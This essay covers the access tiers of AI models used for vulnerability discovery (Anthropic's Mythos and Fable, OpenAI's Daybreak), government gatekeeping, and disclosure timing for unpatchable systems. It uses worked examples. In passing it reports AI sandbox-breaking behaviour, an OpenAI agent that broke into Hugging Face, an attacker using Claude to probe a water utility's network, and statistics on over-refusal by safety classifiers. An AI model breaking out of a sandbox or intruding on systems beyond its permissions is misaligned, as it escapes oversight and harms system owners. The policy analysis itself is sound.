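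Katie Moussouris predicted in the summer that most organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. That looks too pessimistic under the October terms, at least on paper, because Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. A small waterworks could apply and hope for a decision in two days. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), down from the $25 that Glasswing members were to pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. But the waterworks still needs someone who knows what to ask the model and can act on its answers.

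An operator may also need more than the lowest tier offers. To find out whether an intruder could reach its pumps, it would need an attack exercise, which Defense Access does not cover. If it had no team of its own to run one, it would have to hire a testing firm with both higher-tier access and permission to serve clients.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Developers do not have to train a separate model for each group of users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says that the two are the same underlying model, as Anthropic had said of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Fable's safeguards cover biology as well as cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply to use Mythos for work in either field.

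Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse certain requests and by running separate programs, called *classifiers*, that screen its inputs and outputs. Both methods make mistakes, and each mistaken refusal wastes an honest user's time. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If both statements hold up, ordinary programmers using the public model now lose much less time to mistaken refusals, and fewer of them need verification.

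OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with requests for advanced security work, on a test that OpenAI wrote itself. GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards complied with 1.5% of them. Removing the outer screening for members of the lower access tier raised this only to 2%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, complied with 95%. Lower-tier members can get help with reviewing code or investigating an intrusion, but hardly any with the most sensitive tasks.

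### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began giving vetted defenders access earlier than Anthropic, and at first let in more people. It published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February. In April, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle of broad access for defenders that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview.

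In August OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as vulnerability research and attack exercises. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the change to defenders' complaints about how often leading models refused their requests.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest warning level, and that the company planned to limit the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers. Under OpenAI's current terms, Blue members who use the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, get the same safeguards as the general public. Only Red members get fewer refusals from it, and individuals cannot apply for Red. The most specialised model,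 GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations may also have to pass a business identity check, followed by OpenAI's review of their suitability.

Independent researchers' access to OpenAI's models has narrowed as the models have improved, much as the 2025 framework anticipated. Their access has widened at Anthropic, where a verified individual can now use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. The companies' access tiers do not match exactly, but their positions have roughly reversed since April, which suggests that they are still working out who should get access.

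OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay application form with terms in English, sets out legal consequences for misuse. A customer that breaks the terms must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, without the usual limit on the amount, and can lose access without a refund. Poorer infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can ask for financial help through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

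Daybreak members may examine only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A factory can meet this condition for an abandoned controller because it owns the machine. An immutable smart contract that nobody administers may have no one who can give permission to test it.

Vetting customers also does not control what a model does by itself. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and Axios reported in August that the company was still investigating. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but accepts that reduced safeguards bring risks from misaligned models as well as from malicious users. It advises customers to run security work in a closed environment, away from live systems. This is easier for a software company, which can copy its program, than for an old plant, which may have no machinery to test on except what it is running.

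### The government as gatekeeper

The US government now helps decide who gets the strongest models. It takes part in reviewing applications for Anthropic's top tier, and it worked with Anthropic on the first release of Mythos 5. A June 2026 executive order went further by calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

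Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June because of Commerce Department export controls, and the models later returned with new safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable blocked the technique behind the government's action "in over 99% of cases". That figure does not measure resistance to other techniques.

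OpenAI, too, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. This seems a fair description of the incentives, because a company that has seen a rival lose its two best products overnight has good reason to seek approval before a release, even though the order calls this voluntary. But the order gives the government no general power to refuse a release, and a true licensing system would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal.

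Early government access could help owners who cannot patch if officials used the time to warn them. Thirty days is enough time to tell utilities to disconnect a type of controller, but far too little to replace it. Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials give such warnings. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works. OpenAI's separate terms for government customers forbid offensive operations, but the public does not know whether a similar limit applies to models the government receives before release.

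### A head start on what?

Supporters of vetted access base their case mainly on the offensive overhang. The longer trusted defenders have a model before attackers get an equally capable one, the fewer flaws are left to exploit. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) called this head start an "asymmetric advantage".

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. That lead time is useful for software that is still maintained. Researchers had suggested in 2025 that major software makers get a standard 90 days with a new model to examine their own products. Even an organisation that takes 60 days to install a patch could complete one full cycle of review and patching within six months.

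Supporters of giving vetted defenders access first assume that makers will use the head start to write patches and that users will install them. Neither is possible for a controller that cannot be patched. On its form for access credits, OpenAI asks applicants how the money would help them "find, prioritize, and fix" vulnerabilities. A utility with such a controller could truthfully describe only finding and prioritizing them.

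Supporters can reply that defenders could use the head start for work other than patching. In the same May update, Anthropic recommended hardening network settings, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping thorough logs, because these measures do not depend on any one patch arriving. But it acknowledged that this advice was not new. A utility could have followed it without Mythos. Early access has narrower benefits, such as helping the utility decide which connection to cut first or test whether a barrier holds.

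The 2025 researchers mention compensating controls as a way to gain time until a patch is ready. If no patch is coming, the control has to last for the life of the equipment. Anthropic's suggestion that models could rebuild old software in safer programming languages is more ambitious, and it might mean that some "unpatchable" systems could be fixed if someone paid for the work. Rebuilding works only where the hardware accepts new software and someone is willing to validate the result.

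Vetted access may protect unpatchable systems more by delaying attackers than by helping defenders. The delay helps even an owner who can't use the model. Its length depends on how well the access controls keep attackers out and how soon an equivalent open-weight model appears, and very little on how many defenders have access.

A head start also creates a risk of theft, which the usual argument leaves out. Defenders who search for flaws build up lists of them, and the 2025 researchers warn that anyone with privileged access becomes a valuable target for attackers. If the flaws are in a controller that nobody can update, a stolen list stays useful until the last of those controllers is switched off or cut off from the network, whereas a stolen list of Firefox flaws loses most of its value within weeks of Mozilla shipping the fixes.

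## The case for special rules for unpatchable targets

When Anthropic or OpenAI decides whether to give someone a less restricted model, it mostly examines the applicant. Under a target-specific rule, the company would also consider the system the applicant wants to search for vulnerabilities, and would set stricter conditions if nobody could repair that system. For example, a hospital might search its own website under the ordinary terms but have to meet further conditions before searching an old scanner.

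Schneier and Raghavan supply the starting point. In their April essay on Schneier on Security, they argue that "we must separate the patchable from the unpatchable" when deciding how to protect systems. They do not propose separate rules for access to AI models. The argument for such rules takes their distinction further:

1. In a patchable system, finding a flaw can end the danger, because a fix can follow. In an unpatchable system it cannot.
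2. Searching an unpatchable system therefore does less for defenders.
3. A flaw in such a system stays useful to attackers for longer.
4. Developers should therefore demand more before they let anyone search one.

### Help without a patch

Even without a patch, a utility can end the danger from a flawed controller by disconnecting the device from every network. The owner's ability to respond limits the value of searching for vulnerabilities, and the lack of a patch is only one obstacle to responding.

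AI may also make other responses cheaper. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint on equipment so rare that only a dozen units may exist. Security companies had little reason to design protection for such equipment, but Wieczorek thinks AI agents can now tailor protection to it. GuidePoint sells security services, so he has an interest in this claim. He also accepts that AI will not settle who takes responsibility for such decisions.

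Some supposedly unpatchable systems may be repairable. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, model access, and technical help. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), teams developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running. OpenAI does not say what was patched, and it may have been ordinary office software. Still, a rule that treated every water system as unpatchable could have slowed this work.

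A supporter of special rules can accept all this and claim only that owners of old equipment usually respond more slowly and less completely than Mozilla does. That is probably right, and it is a reason to ask whether a particular owner can respond, but it doesn't justify assuming that none can.

### How much longer a flaw stays useful

Let *R* be the number of months until someone repairs, isolates or retires a flawed system, and *D* the number of months until attackers would find the flaw on their own. If a defender's finding leaks immediately, attackers gain extra months to exploit the flaw, equal to the smaller of *R* and *D*.

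Leaking a browser flaw that will disappear within two months adds at most two months of exposure. For a controller that will run unprotected for another ten years, the added exposure depends on when attackers would have found the flaw anyway. It is one year if they would have found it in a year, and the full ten if they would never have found it. Leaking a flaw in an unpatchable system is therefore disastrous only if the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden for a long time.

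The benefit of a search depends just as heavily on what the owner does. Suppose attackers will find the controller's flaw in a year, every month of exposure is equally bad, and the owner isolates the controller three months after the search. Without the search, the controller would be exposed for 108 months. With it, the controller is exposed for three months if the finding leaks, and otherwise not at all. If the owner does nothing, the search prevents no exposure, and a leak adds a year of it.

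The search can do more harm than good if the same controller has other owners. If the finding leaks and they do nothing, each of them suffers 12 more months of exposure, while the diligent owner avoids 105 months. With nine or more such owners, the total harm exceeds the benefit. If the chance of a leak is one in ten, that happens on average at about 90 owners. The numbers are only illustrative, but they are a reason for a developer to ask who else runs the equipment and whether anyone will warn them.

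*D* already appears to be short for much of this equipment. Schneier and Raghavan say flaws in connected appliances and industrial equipment are easy to find "even without powerful AI". Doc McConnell of Finite State, formerly of CISA, told Alspach that much of what his side has seen in operational technology needs nothing "particularly novel". Attackers can often use weak passwords or equipment that owners have left open to the internet, and restricting searches would do little about either.

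The case for restriction is stronger for rare equipment that nobody has examined, because its flaws might otherwise stay hidden for years. But Wieczorek says that studying an unfamiliar system with a language model takes "$3 and three minutes". This sounds like a figure of speech rather than a measurement, though if it is even roughly right, rarity will not protect such equipment for long.

### From long-lived flaws to a stricter gate

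Even if searching unpatchable systems for vulnerabilities helps defenders less and attackers more, stricter access rules make sense only if they hinder attackers more than they hinder defenders. An understaffed utility may give up if it has to fill out another form, while a criminal can avoid the rules by using an open-weight model.

Supporters can answer that general safety thresholds understate the danger to weak systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's "Critical" rating means the model can, with the right tools and access, find new flaws in several well-defended systems and work out how to use them without step-by-step human guidance. Old controllers are seldom well protected, so a much weaker model might be able to attack one. A developer that tied its safeguards to this threshold alone would introduce them too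 late to protect such equipment.

Attackers may also need more help with industrial equipment than with ordinary office computers. In January, an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, then used Claude to investigate the network. Claude identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial equipment, according to Alspach's summary of an account by the security firm Dragos. A target-specific rule would most hinder attackers who lack specialist knowledge of such equipment, provided they cannot get the same help from an open-weight model.

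### What developers single out today

Anthropic added a section on computer, network and infrastructure compromise to its rules in September 2025 (*Usage Policy Update*, 2025). The current rules took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The *Usage Policy* forbids using Anthropic's models to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water treatment facilities and medical devices. A separate clause forbids unauthorised access to critical systems, such as election, healthcare and financial systems.

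Those clauses concern attacks. For vulnerability searches, Anthropic applies the same rule to every kind of target. The user must own or operate the system, have its owner's authorisation, or work within an authorised bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or a vulnerability disclosure policy. Anthropic's policy does not mention smart contracts, although Protos has reported that one of the company's public models refused to find flaws in them. The policy also does not distinguish systems that owners can patch from those they cannot.

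Anthropic's top access tier, for attack exercises on critical systems, comes closest to a rule for a class of targets. Its examples include power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what the tier below does not let them do. Anthropic sorts targets by importance, not by whether anyone can repair them, so a bank-transfer system with a large engineering team falls into the top tier and an obscure infusion pump may not. Its listed reasons for turning an organisation away include doubts about its identity, its line of work and the risk that someone might divert the capability, but not an inability to act on what it finds.

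OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid breaching another person's system but do not single out any type of system. A separate rule bans automating high-stakes actions in areas such as critical infrastructure and medicine without human review. This rule would restrict a model that operates a pump, but not one that only reads the pump's code. OpenAI has also distinguished systems in live use from isolated test environments. It gives a mock attack on production systems as an example of a highly sensitive request that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even without outer screening.

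Neither company's published rules treat unpatchable systems as a separate category. Developers could borrow one from CISA's June directive, which lets US agencies leave some flaws until the next system upgrade. But CISA uses that category to set repair deadlines, not to decide who may look for flaws.

### Five possible rules

An AI developer could have its model refuse to search a class of target, such as medical devices, for vulnerabilities. This rule is easy to state and needs no paperwork. But it also stops every honest owner from using the model to search their own systems, and it works only if the model can identify what the code is for.

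Requiring proof of ownership or authorisation is much less drastic. Both companies already require users to have authority to search a system, but they mostly take the user's word for it. Anthropic asks for proof only from applicants to its top tier. Proof would show that an applicant has the right to search the system, but not whether they can do anything about the vulnerabilities they find.

Another option is to let the model report a flaw but not write a working exploit. Anthropic's tiers already work partly this way. According to Anthropic, its public models can find vulnerabilities in a user's own source code, but its safeguards may interrupt work to confirm that an exploit works. Exploit development requires the middle tier. This approach has two weaknesses for unpatchable systems. An owner may need a demonstration before agreeing to shut down a production line, since the alarm could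 be false. A flaw report also gives an attacker much of what an exploit requires. On one of OpenAI's tests of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than two of the company's earlier models. A thief who steals a report about a ten-year-old controller can wait for a better model to write the exploit, because the flaw will still be there.

Developers could also allow searches only in supervised laboratories. Supervision would reduce the chance of a leak, and isolation would prevent accidents on live machinery. However, someone would have to pay for the laboratories, and a plant could not send in its only controller while it is running the pumps. The plant could have the model search the working controller instead, but if a model's output can move industrial equipment without human approval, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can stop it and safety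 limits that do not depend on the model. The second requirement is hard to meet when the controller being searched also enforces the limits.

Finally, AI developers could require applicants to submit a protection plan before the search. The plan would name the connections to cut if a flaw turned up, the person with authority to cut them, where the findings would be stored, and the other owners to warn. This is the only one of the five rules that directly addresses *R*, and neither company's published application requirements include such a plan. But a plan written before anyone knows the flaw may be vague, and AI developers are poorly placed to judge whether a waterworks can run its pumps by hand. A dishonest applicant could also write an excellent plan, so developers would still need to check identity and authority.

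### Four hard cases

The table gives an assessment of how each rule would work in four awkward situations.

| Rule | Library shared by a web server and an infusion pump | Ownerless contract holding funds | Hospital device whose maker is gone | Utility's own controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the class | Blocks the server's repair or misses the pump | Leaves the funds at risk | Leaves only general precautions | Stops the owner |
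| Proof of authority | Maintainers can supply it | Nobody may be able to supply it | Hospital can supply it | Utility can supply it |
| Flaw but no exploit | Usually enough for a fix | May prevent a rescue | Enough to justify isolation | Does not test the isolation |
| Laboratory only | Slow, for code anyone can download | Feasible on a copy | Feasible with a spare device | Hard without a spare unit |
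| Protection plan | Must cover both products | Needs someone able to move the funds | Isolate or replace | Isolate or replace |

A shared library is the hardest case for any rule based on targets, because a model cannot identify every product that uses the library by reading its code. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a library used by both a web server and a pump, and the maintainers publish a fix. The server's owner installs it within weeks, but the pump keeps an old copy of the library. Attackers can now compare the two versions, and Alspach reports that they can use AI to study a vendor's patch for clues to the vulnerability. Publishing the fix may therefore make the pump easier to attack.

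Classifying the library as a medical component would deny its maintainers help with a flaw that might affect thousands of servers, but if it were classified as ordinary software, the special rule would never apply to the pump. Asking the applicant would not help either, because many owners know little about the software in their equipment. The developer can leave the search unrestricted and still require the finder, once a flaw turns up, to look for affected devices and warn their makers before the public fix.

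An ownerless contract may have nobody to authorise a search and no bug bounty or disclosure policy to substitute for permission. Its depositors own the funds but not the program. Under a strict reading of the current terms, an honest researcher could not search it, even though anyone can read its code. A ban on exploits might also prevent a white-hat rescue, in which someone moves the assets to safety before a thief takes them, because the rescuer may have to exploit the flaw. A developer could make an exception for an established rescue group with a plan for returning the money. Without such a plan, permitting a search would be hard to distinguish from permitting theft.

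The hospital is in a better position because it owns the device, so it can authorise the search and disconnect or replace the device afterwards. But the manufacturer, which would normally warn other customers, no longer exists, so the hospital's plan would need to include a regulator or health-sector body that could pass on the warning. Otherwise, the hospital might protect itself but create undisclosed knowledge of a flaw that endangers every other hospital with the same model.

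A utility should easily get approval to examine its own controller, and a rule that prevents this has failed. Proof of ownership and a short protection plan would be enough for a defensive search. If many other utilities use the controller, the developer could add conditions on storing and sharing the findings. Requiring a full laboratory would be excessive unless the search could disturb equipment in use.

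### Letting owners go first

The opposite proposal is to give owners and makers of unpatchable systems earlier access than everyone else. An owner who needs 12 months to isolate a plant must learn of a flaw 12 months before attackers do, whereas Mozilla needs only a few weeks. If a developer gives all organisations the same 90 days of early access, those that can repair their products fastest benefit most, and the slow ones are still exposed when the period ends.

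OpenAI has moved partway towards this. In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued against confining capable models to a few approved partners, and promised to reach small hospitals and water utilities through intermediaries, including managed security providers, sector organisations and programmes that CISA supports. OpenAI then put the financial sector first. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, aiming for recipients to use the access within six months. It gives priority to operators of essential services, such as water and electricity, and to local governments, smaller banks and other organisations with limited security resources.

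The programme offers cheaper access and practical help, but not a head start over other customers. OpenAI describes its goal as fixing vulnerabilities faster, so an operator that can only isolate its equipment may benefit more from the training than from the model. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that many of these organisations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they defend.

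Giving such owners priority could put the longest-lasting secrets in the hands of organisations with the weakest security. Intermediaries reduce this risk, but TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that they take on more of the risk of overseeing the tools. A security provider that serves a hundred utilities may also hold findings about all of them, so a single break-in could expose them all.

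A developer could give a utility early access and still require it to show how it would contain a flaw and protect the findings. If the controller's maker is still in business, it would often be a better first recipient than the utility, because it could search the product once and warn every customer. If a thousand utilities searched separately, they could each end up with a record of the same flaw that had to be kept secret.

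## The case for controlling what is published

A company whose AI model finds a flaw in someone else's controller has to decide whom to tell, and when. Supporters of controlled publication would delay publishing the findings when nobody can repair the product, without changing who can use the search tools. Finders who don't accept the delay could still publish.

### Why disclosure has deadlines

CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* lists the parties that can take part in coordinated disclosure: the finder, the person who reports the flaw (often the same person), the maker, a neutral coordinator and the *deployers*, the organisations that run the product. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a coordinator since the 1980s. When no patch is possible, the deployers matter most, because only they can isolate or replace the product.

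Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used products for flaws, set publication deadlines out of frustration with makers. For over a decade its researchers had let makers choose when to publish, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team now gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace if a fix is about to ship. By July 2025 makers had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws, and the team had published 95 without a fix.

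Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers. Its reports usually cover only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have used a different flaw. A patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The threat of publication also makes companies respond faster. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

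Most of this reasoning fails for a system that nobody can patch. A deadline cannot speed up a fix that nobody can write, and without a fix, the exposure lasts as long as the equipment. AI models have also reduced the work needed to turn a report into an attack, and an old controller has fewer layers of protection than a browser, so one flaw may be enough to compromise it. Publication can still push makers to design the next product better and buyers to replace the current one, but those benefits take years.

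### When no fix will come

Little existing guidance covers this problem. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* notes that fixing an embedded device may require new firmware or even physical replacement, neither of which can happen quickly. After nearly three decades of coordinating disclosures, CERT/CC concluded that "there is no single right answer" to many of the controversies about disclosure. It lists publishing information as one way to reduce harm, along with making a flaw harder to exploit.

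CERT/CC's deadline for publishing a flaw is 45 days, according to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an online guide for researchers. It ordinarily publishes then whether or not a patch exists, but can do so earlier or later in unusual cases. When a maker has a history of threatening researchers, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests going through a coordinator or reporting anonymously. It still recommends giving the maker a chance to resolve the flaw before publishing.

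The international standards ISO/IEC 29147, on vulnerability disclosure, and ISO/IEC 30111, on handling vulnerability reports, describe what each party should do but set no universal deadline. Guidelines from FIRST, an association of incident response teams, for cases that involve several makers also leave the timing to the parties. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) likewise calls timing "a policy decision rather than a universal timer".

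Project Zero has the clearest rule. If a maker says it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the technical details and labels the report "WontFix". It reasons that the maker has in effect declared that the problem is not a security flaw, so the details need not stay private. Publishing puts useful pressure on a company that dismisses a serious report, but it makes little sense when the company accepts the report and cannot change the product.

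The team applies the same deadlines to hardware. It accepts that hardware makers face difficult constraints but thinks they can still reduce the danger within a reasonable time. It extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, for the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown, brought the total deadline to 216 days, a small part of an industrial controller's working life.

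Project Zero also usually refuses to send its reports to organisations that use the affected product. In its experience, sharing reports under embargo increases leaks, slows patches and leads to inconsistent decisions about who receives them. This is a serious objection to warning selected owners privately. If there will be no patch, slower patching does not matter, but a leak matters more than it would if a patch were coming.

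In July 2025 Google Project Zero adopted a compromise. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the maker, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often gets stuck between the company that makes a component and the companies that build it into their products, and that users are safe only once they install it. The team's *Reporting Transparency* showed the scheme still running in November 2026, with 90-day deadlines for flaws reported to Apple on 30 October.

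An early notice of this kind could give a plant months to isolate a controller before the details were published. Project Zero considers it harmless because all complex software has flaws, so attackers learn little from hearing that one exists. That argument is convincing for a phone's operating system but less so for a small, obscure device, because an attacker with a cheap search tool gains more from knowing which device to examine.

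### How Anthropic and OpenAI handle their findings

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) cut the normal period before publication from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines.

The company's reasons were that models can now help makers write fixes, and that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, which makes a reported flaw unlikely to stay private for months. Only the second reason applies to an unpatchable product, because writing fixes faster does not help a hospital whose scanner accepts no new code.

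Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for delay. Its deadlines apply "unless we determine a compelling security-related reason otherwise", and Anthropic may add 14 days if the maker shows progress. Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, or longer if the patch is unusually complex to install. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy, the November announcement provides for a timeline agreed with the maker, with no upper limit.

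These rules could treat owners of abandoned products worse than owners of slow but supported ones. A manufacturer that is still operating can negotiate for more time. If a manufacturer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator and then publish when the ordinary deadline expires. Read literally, this allows only 30 days before publication for a product with no manufacturer, although its owners have nobody to help them. Anthropic could delay publication for a "compelling" reason, but its policy does not define the term or mention products that nobody can patch.

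Many old industrial products fall outside Anthropic's disclosure policy, which covers open-source software, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation for the research. The policy does cover open-source libraries inside such products. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the new deadlines exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, and that Anthropic did not say which deadline those follow.

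Anthropic has been slower to publish than its rules require. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline as of June 2026, and another 168 due within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still held overdue reports of serious flaws and gave their maintainers 30 more days. By then it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, so strictly enforcing the deadline would have exposed many unfixed programs.

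Before it releases the details of a finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that the released details match the original record. Someone who keeps a flaw in an old controller secret for years could use the same method to show afterwards what they had known.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives the company far more discretion. It sets no strict timelines and keeps reports private by default. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if it cannot reach the maker or if the maker is unlikely to act. It may also tell a limited group, such as CISA or another country's response team. For an abandoned medical device, telling a limited group is more suitable than publishing on a fixed date.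 But nobody outside OpenAI can predict when it will publish or tell whether it has waited too long.

| Finder | Usual deadline | If the maker does not respond | If a fix will be slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Publishes at the deadline | Publishes at the deadline, with rare extensions |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | Tries a coordinator, then publishes at the deadline | Agrees a timeline for hard-to-deploy software |
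| OpenAI | None | May publish or tell a limited group | Decides case by case |

### Three disputes over products that were hard to fix

In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found serious weaknesses in MIFARE Classic, a contactless chip used in transport cards and building passes around the world. They told the Dutch government and the chip's maker, NXP, in March and planned to publish an academic article in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them, arguing that its customers could not replace their systems so quickly.

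The court refused to block publication in July. It gave great weight to freedom of expression and held that any damage would come from the sale of a flawed chip, not from the article. The researchers published on schedule. London began issuing Oyster cards with a different chip about a year later, and the Dutch transport card changed chips in 2011. Many building operators kept the old cards much longer. Publication probably led operators with money and public attention to replace their cards sooner, and left other operators exposed.

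In 2013, an English court granted an injunction restricting what researchers from Radboud and the University of Birmingham could publish about weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. The researchers had warned the chip's manufacturer about nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen and Thales, a technology company with rights in the chip's secret algorithm, sought the injunction. Owners could not download a fix, because a repair meant replacing parts.

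Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary ban, weighing academic freedom against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The researchers had worked out the algorithm from software already on sale online, which suggests that others could have done the same. They turned down an offer to publish a version without the sensitive parts. The article appeared in 2015, after negotiations, with one sentence removed. The ban gave Volkswagen two years, long enough to change new models but far too short for existing cars to leave the road. Meanwhile, thieves could learn from news coverage of the case that a weakness existed.

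The 2016 disclosure of flaws in heart implants had a financial motive. MedSec, a security company, found the flaws in devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bet on a fall in St. Jude's share price, instead of reporting them to St. Jude. The two companies published their claims in August but withheld the details an attacker would need. St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation, and researchers at the University of Michigan questioned part of the evidence.

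In January 2017 the FDA confirmed weaknesses in the transmitter that patients kept at home, and the manufacturer fixed them automatically. That August the FDA announced an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to get it at a clinic because it carried a small risk of disrupting the pacemaker. The FDA knew of no attack on a patient. Public pressure seems to have produced repairs to implanted devices that might easily have looked unpatchable. MedSec could have applied some of that pressure through the FDA, without arranging to profit from patients' alarm.

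All three disputes happened before AI made vulnerabilities easy to find. At the time, a court or a company could reasonably hope that a secret known to one research group would last for years.

### Weighing silence against publication

Raphael Khoury, a reader of Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), suggested returning to an older model by the law professor Peter Swire. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire tried to explain why experts gave opposite advice about disclosure. Open-source programmers said that secrecy provides no security, while soldiers said that "loose lips sink ships." Swire argued that each group was right about its own circumstances, because disclosure can help attackers and defenders by different amounts.

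| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Publish, as open-source projects do | Share with selected people |
| **Helps defenders little** | Publication makes little difference | Keep secret, as armies do |

In Swire's account, secrecy works best against a first attack. It loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn from each one and share what they learn. Defenders can restore some of its value by changing the defence between attacks. Secrecy is therefore weak protection for ordinary software, since an attacker can easily attack a program thousands of times and share the results.

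The owner of an unpatchable system cannot change the flawed part, so secrecy cannot be restored once it is lost. AI discovery also weakens secrecy before the first attack, because an attacker who owns a copy of the product can have a model study it without alerting any defender.

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. It is not Swire's, and the numbers are invented. Let *H* be the harm if attackers exploit a flaw in every system that has it, and let:

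- *q* be the probability that attackers find and use the flaw themselves;
- *d* be the probability that they use it after publication;
- *s* be the share of systems whose owners protect them after publication;
- *r* be the share whose owners protect them after a private notice;
- *k* be the probability that the private notice leaks to attackers.

The expected harm is then:

- silence: *qH*
- publication: *d*(1 − *s*)*H*
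- private notice: (1 − *r*)(*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))*H*

After a private notice, attackers can learn of the flaw by finding it themselves or, if they don't find it, through a leak. Either way, they can harm only the share of systems that remains unprotected. Suppose *d* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.02.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw | Silence | Publication | Private notice |
|---|---|---|---|
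| *q* = 0.1 | 0.10*H* | 0.40*H* | **0.08*H*** |
| *q* = 0.6 | 0.60*H* | **0.40*H*** | 0.43*H* |

With these values, silence is best if the probability *q* that attackers find the flaw is below about 0.045. Private notice is best from there up to about 0.56, and publication is narrowly best above that.

These thresholds depend on how well owners can respond. If publication led owners to protect only 20% of systems, and a private notice only 10%, publication would be best only above about *q* = 0.71. Silence would be best up to about *q* = 0.15, because a private notice would protect few systems and could still leak.

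The result also depends on the risk of a leak. In the first row of the table, private notice is better than silence only if the chance of a leak is below about 5%. The chance might stay that low if the finder tells only a manufacturer, a regulator and a few large operators, but probably not if the finder tells thousands of utilities.

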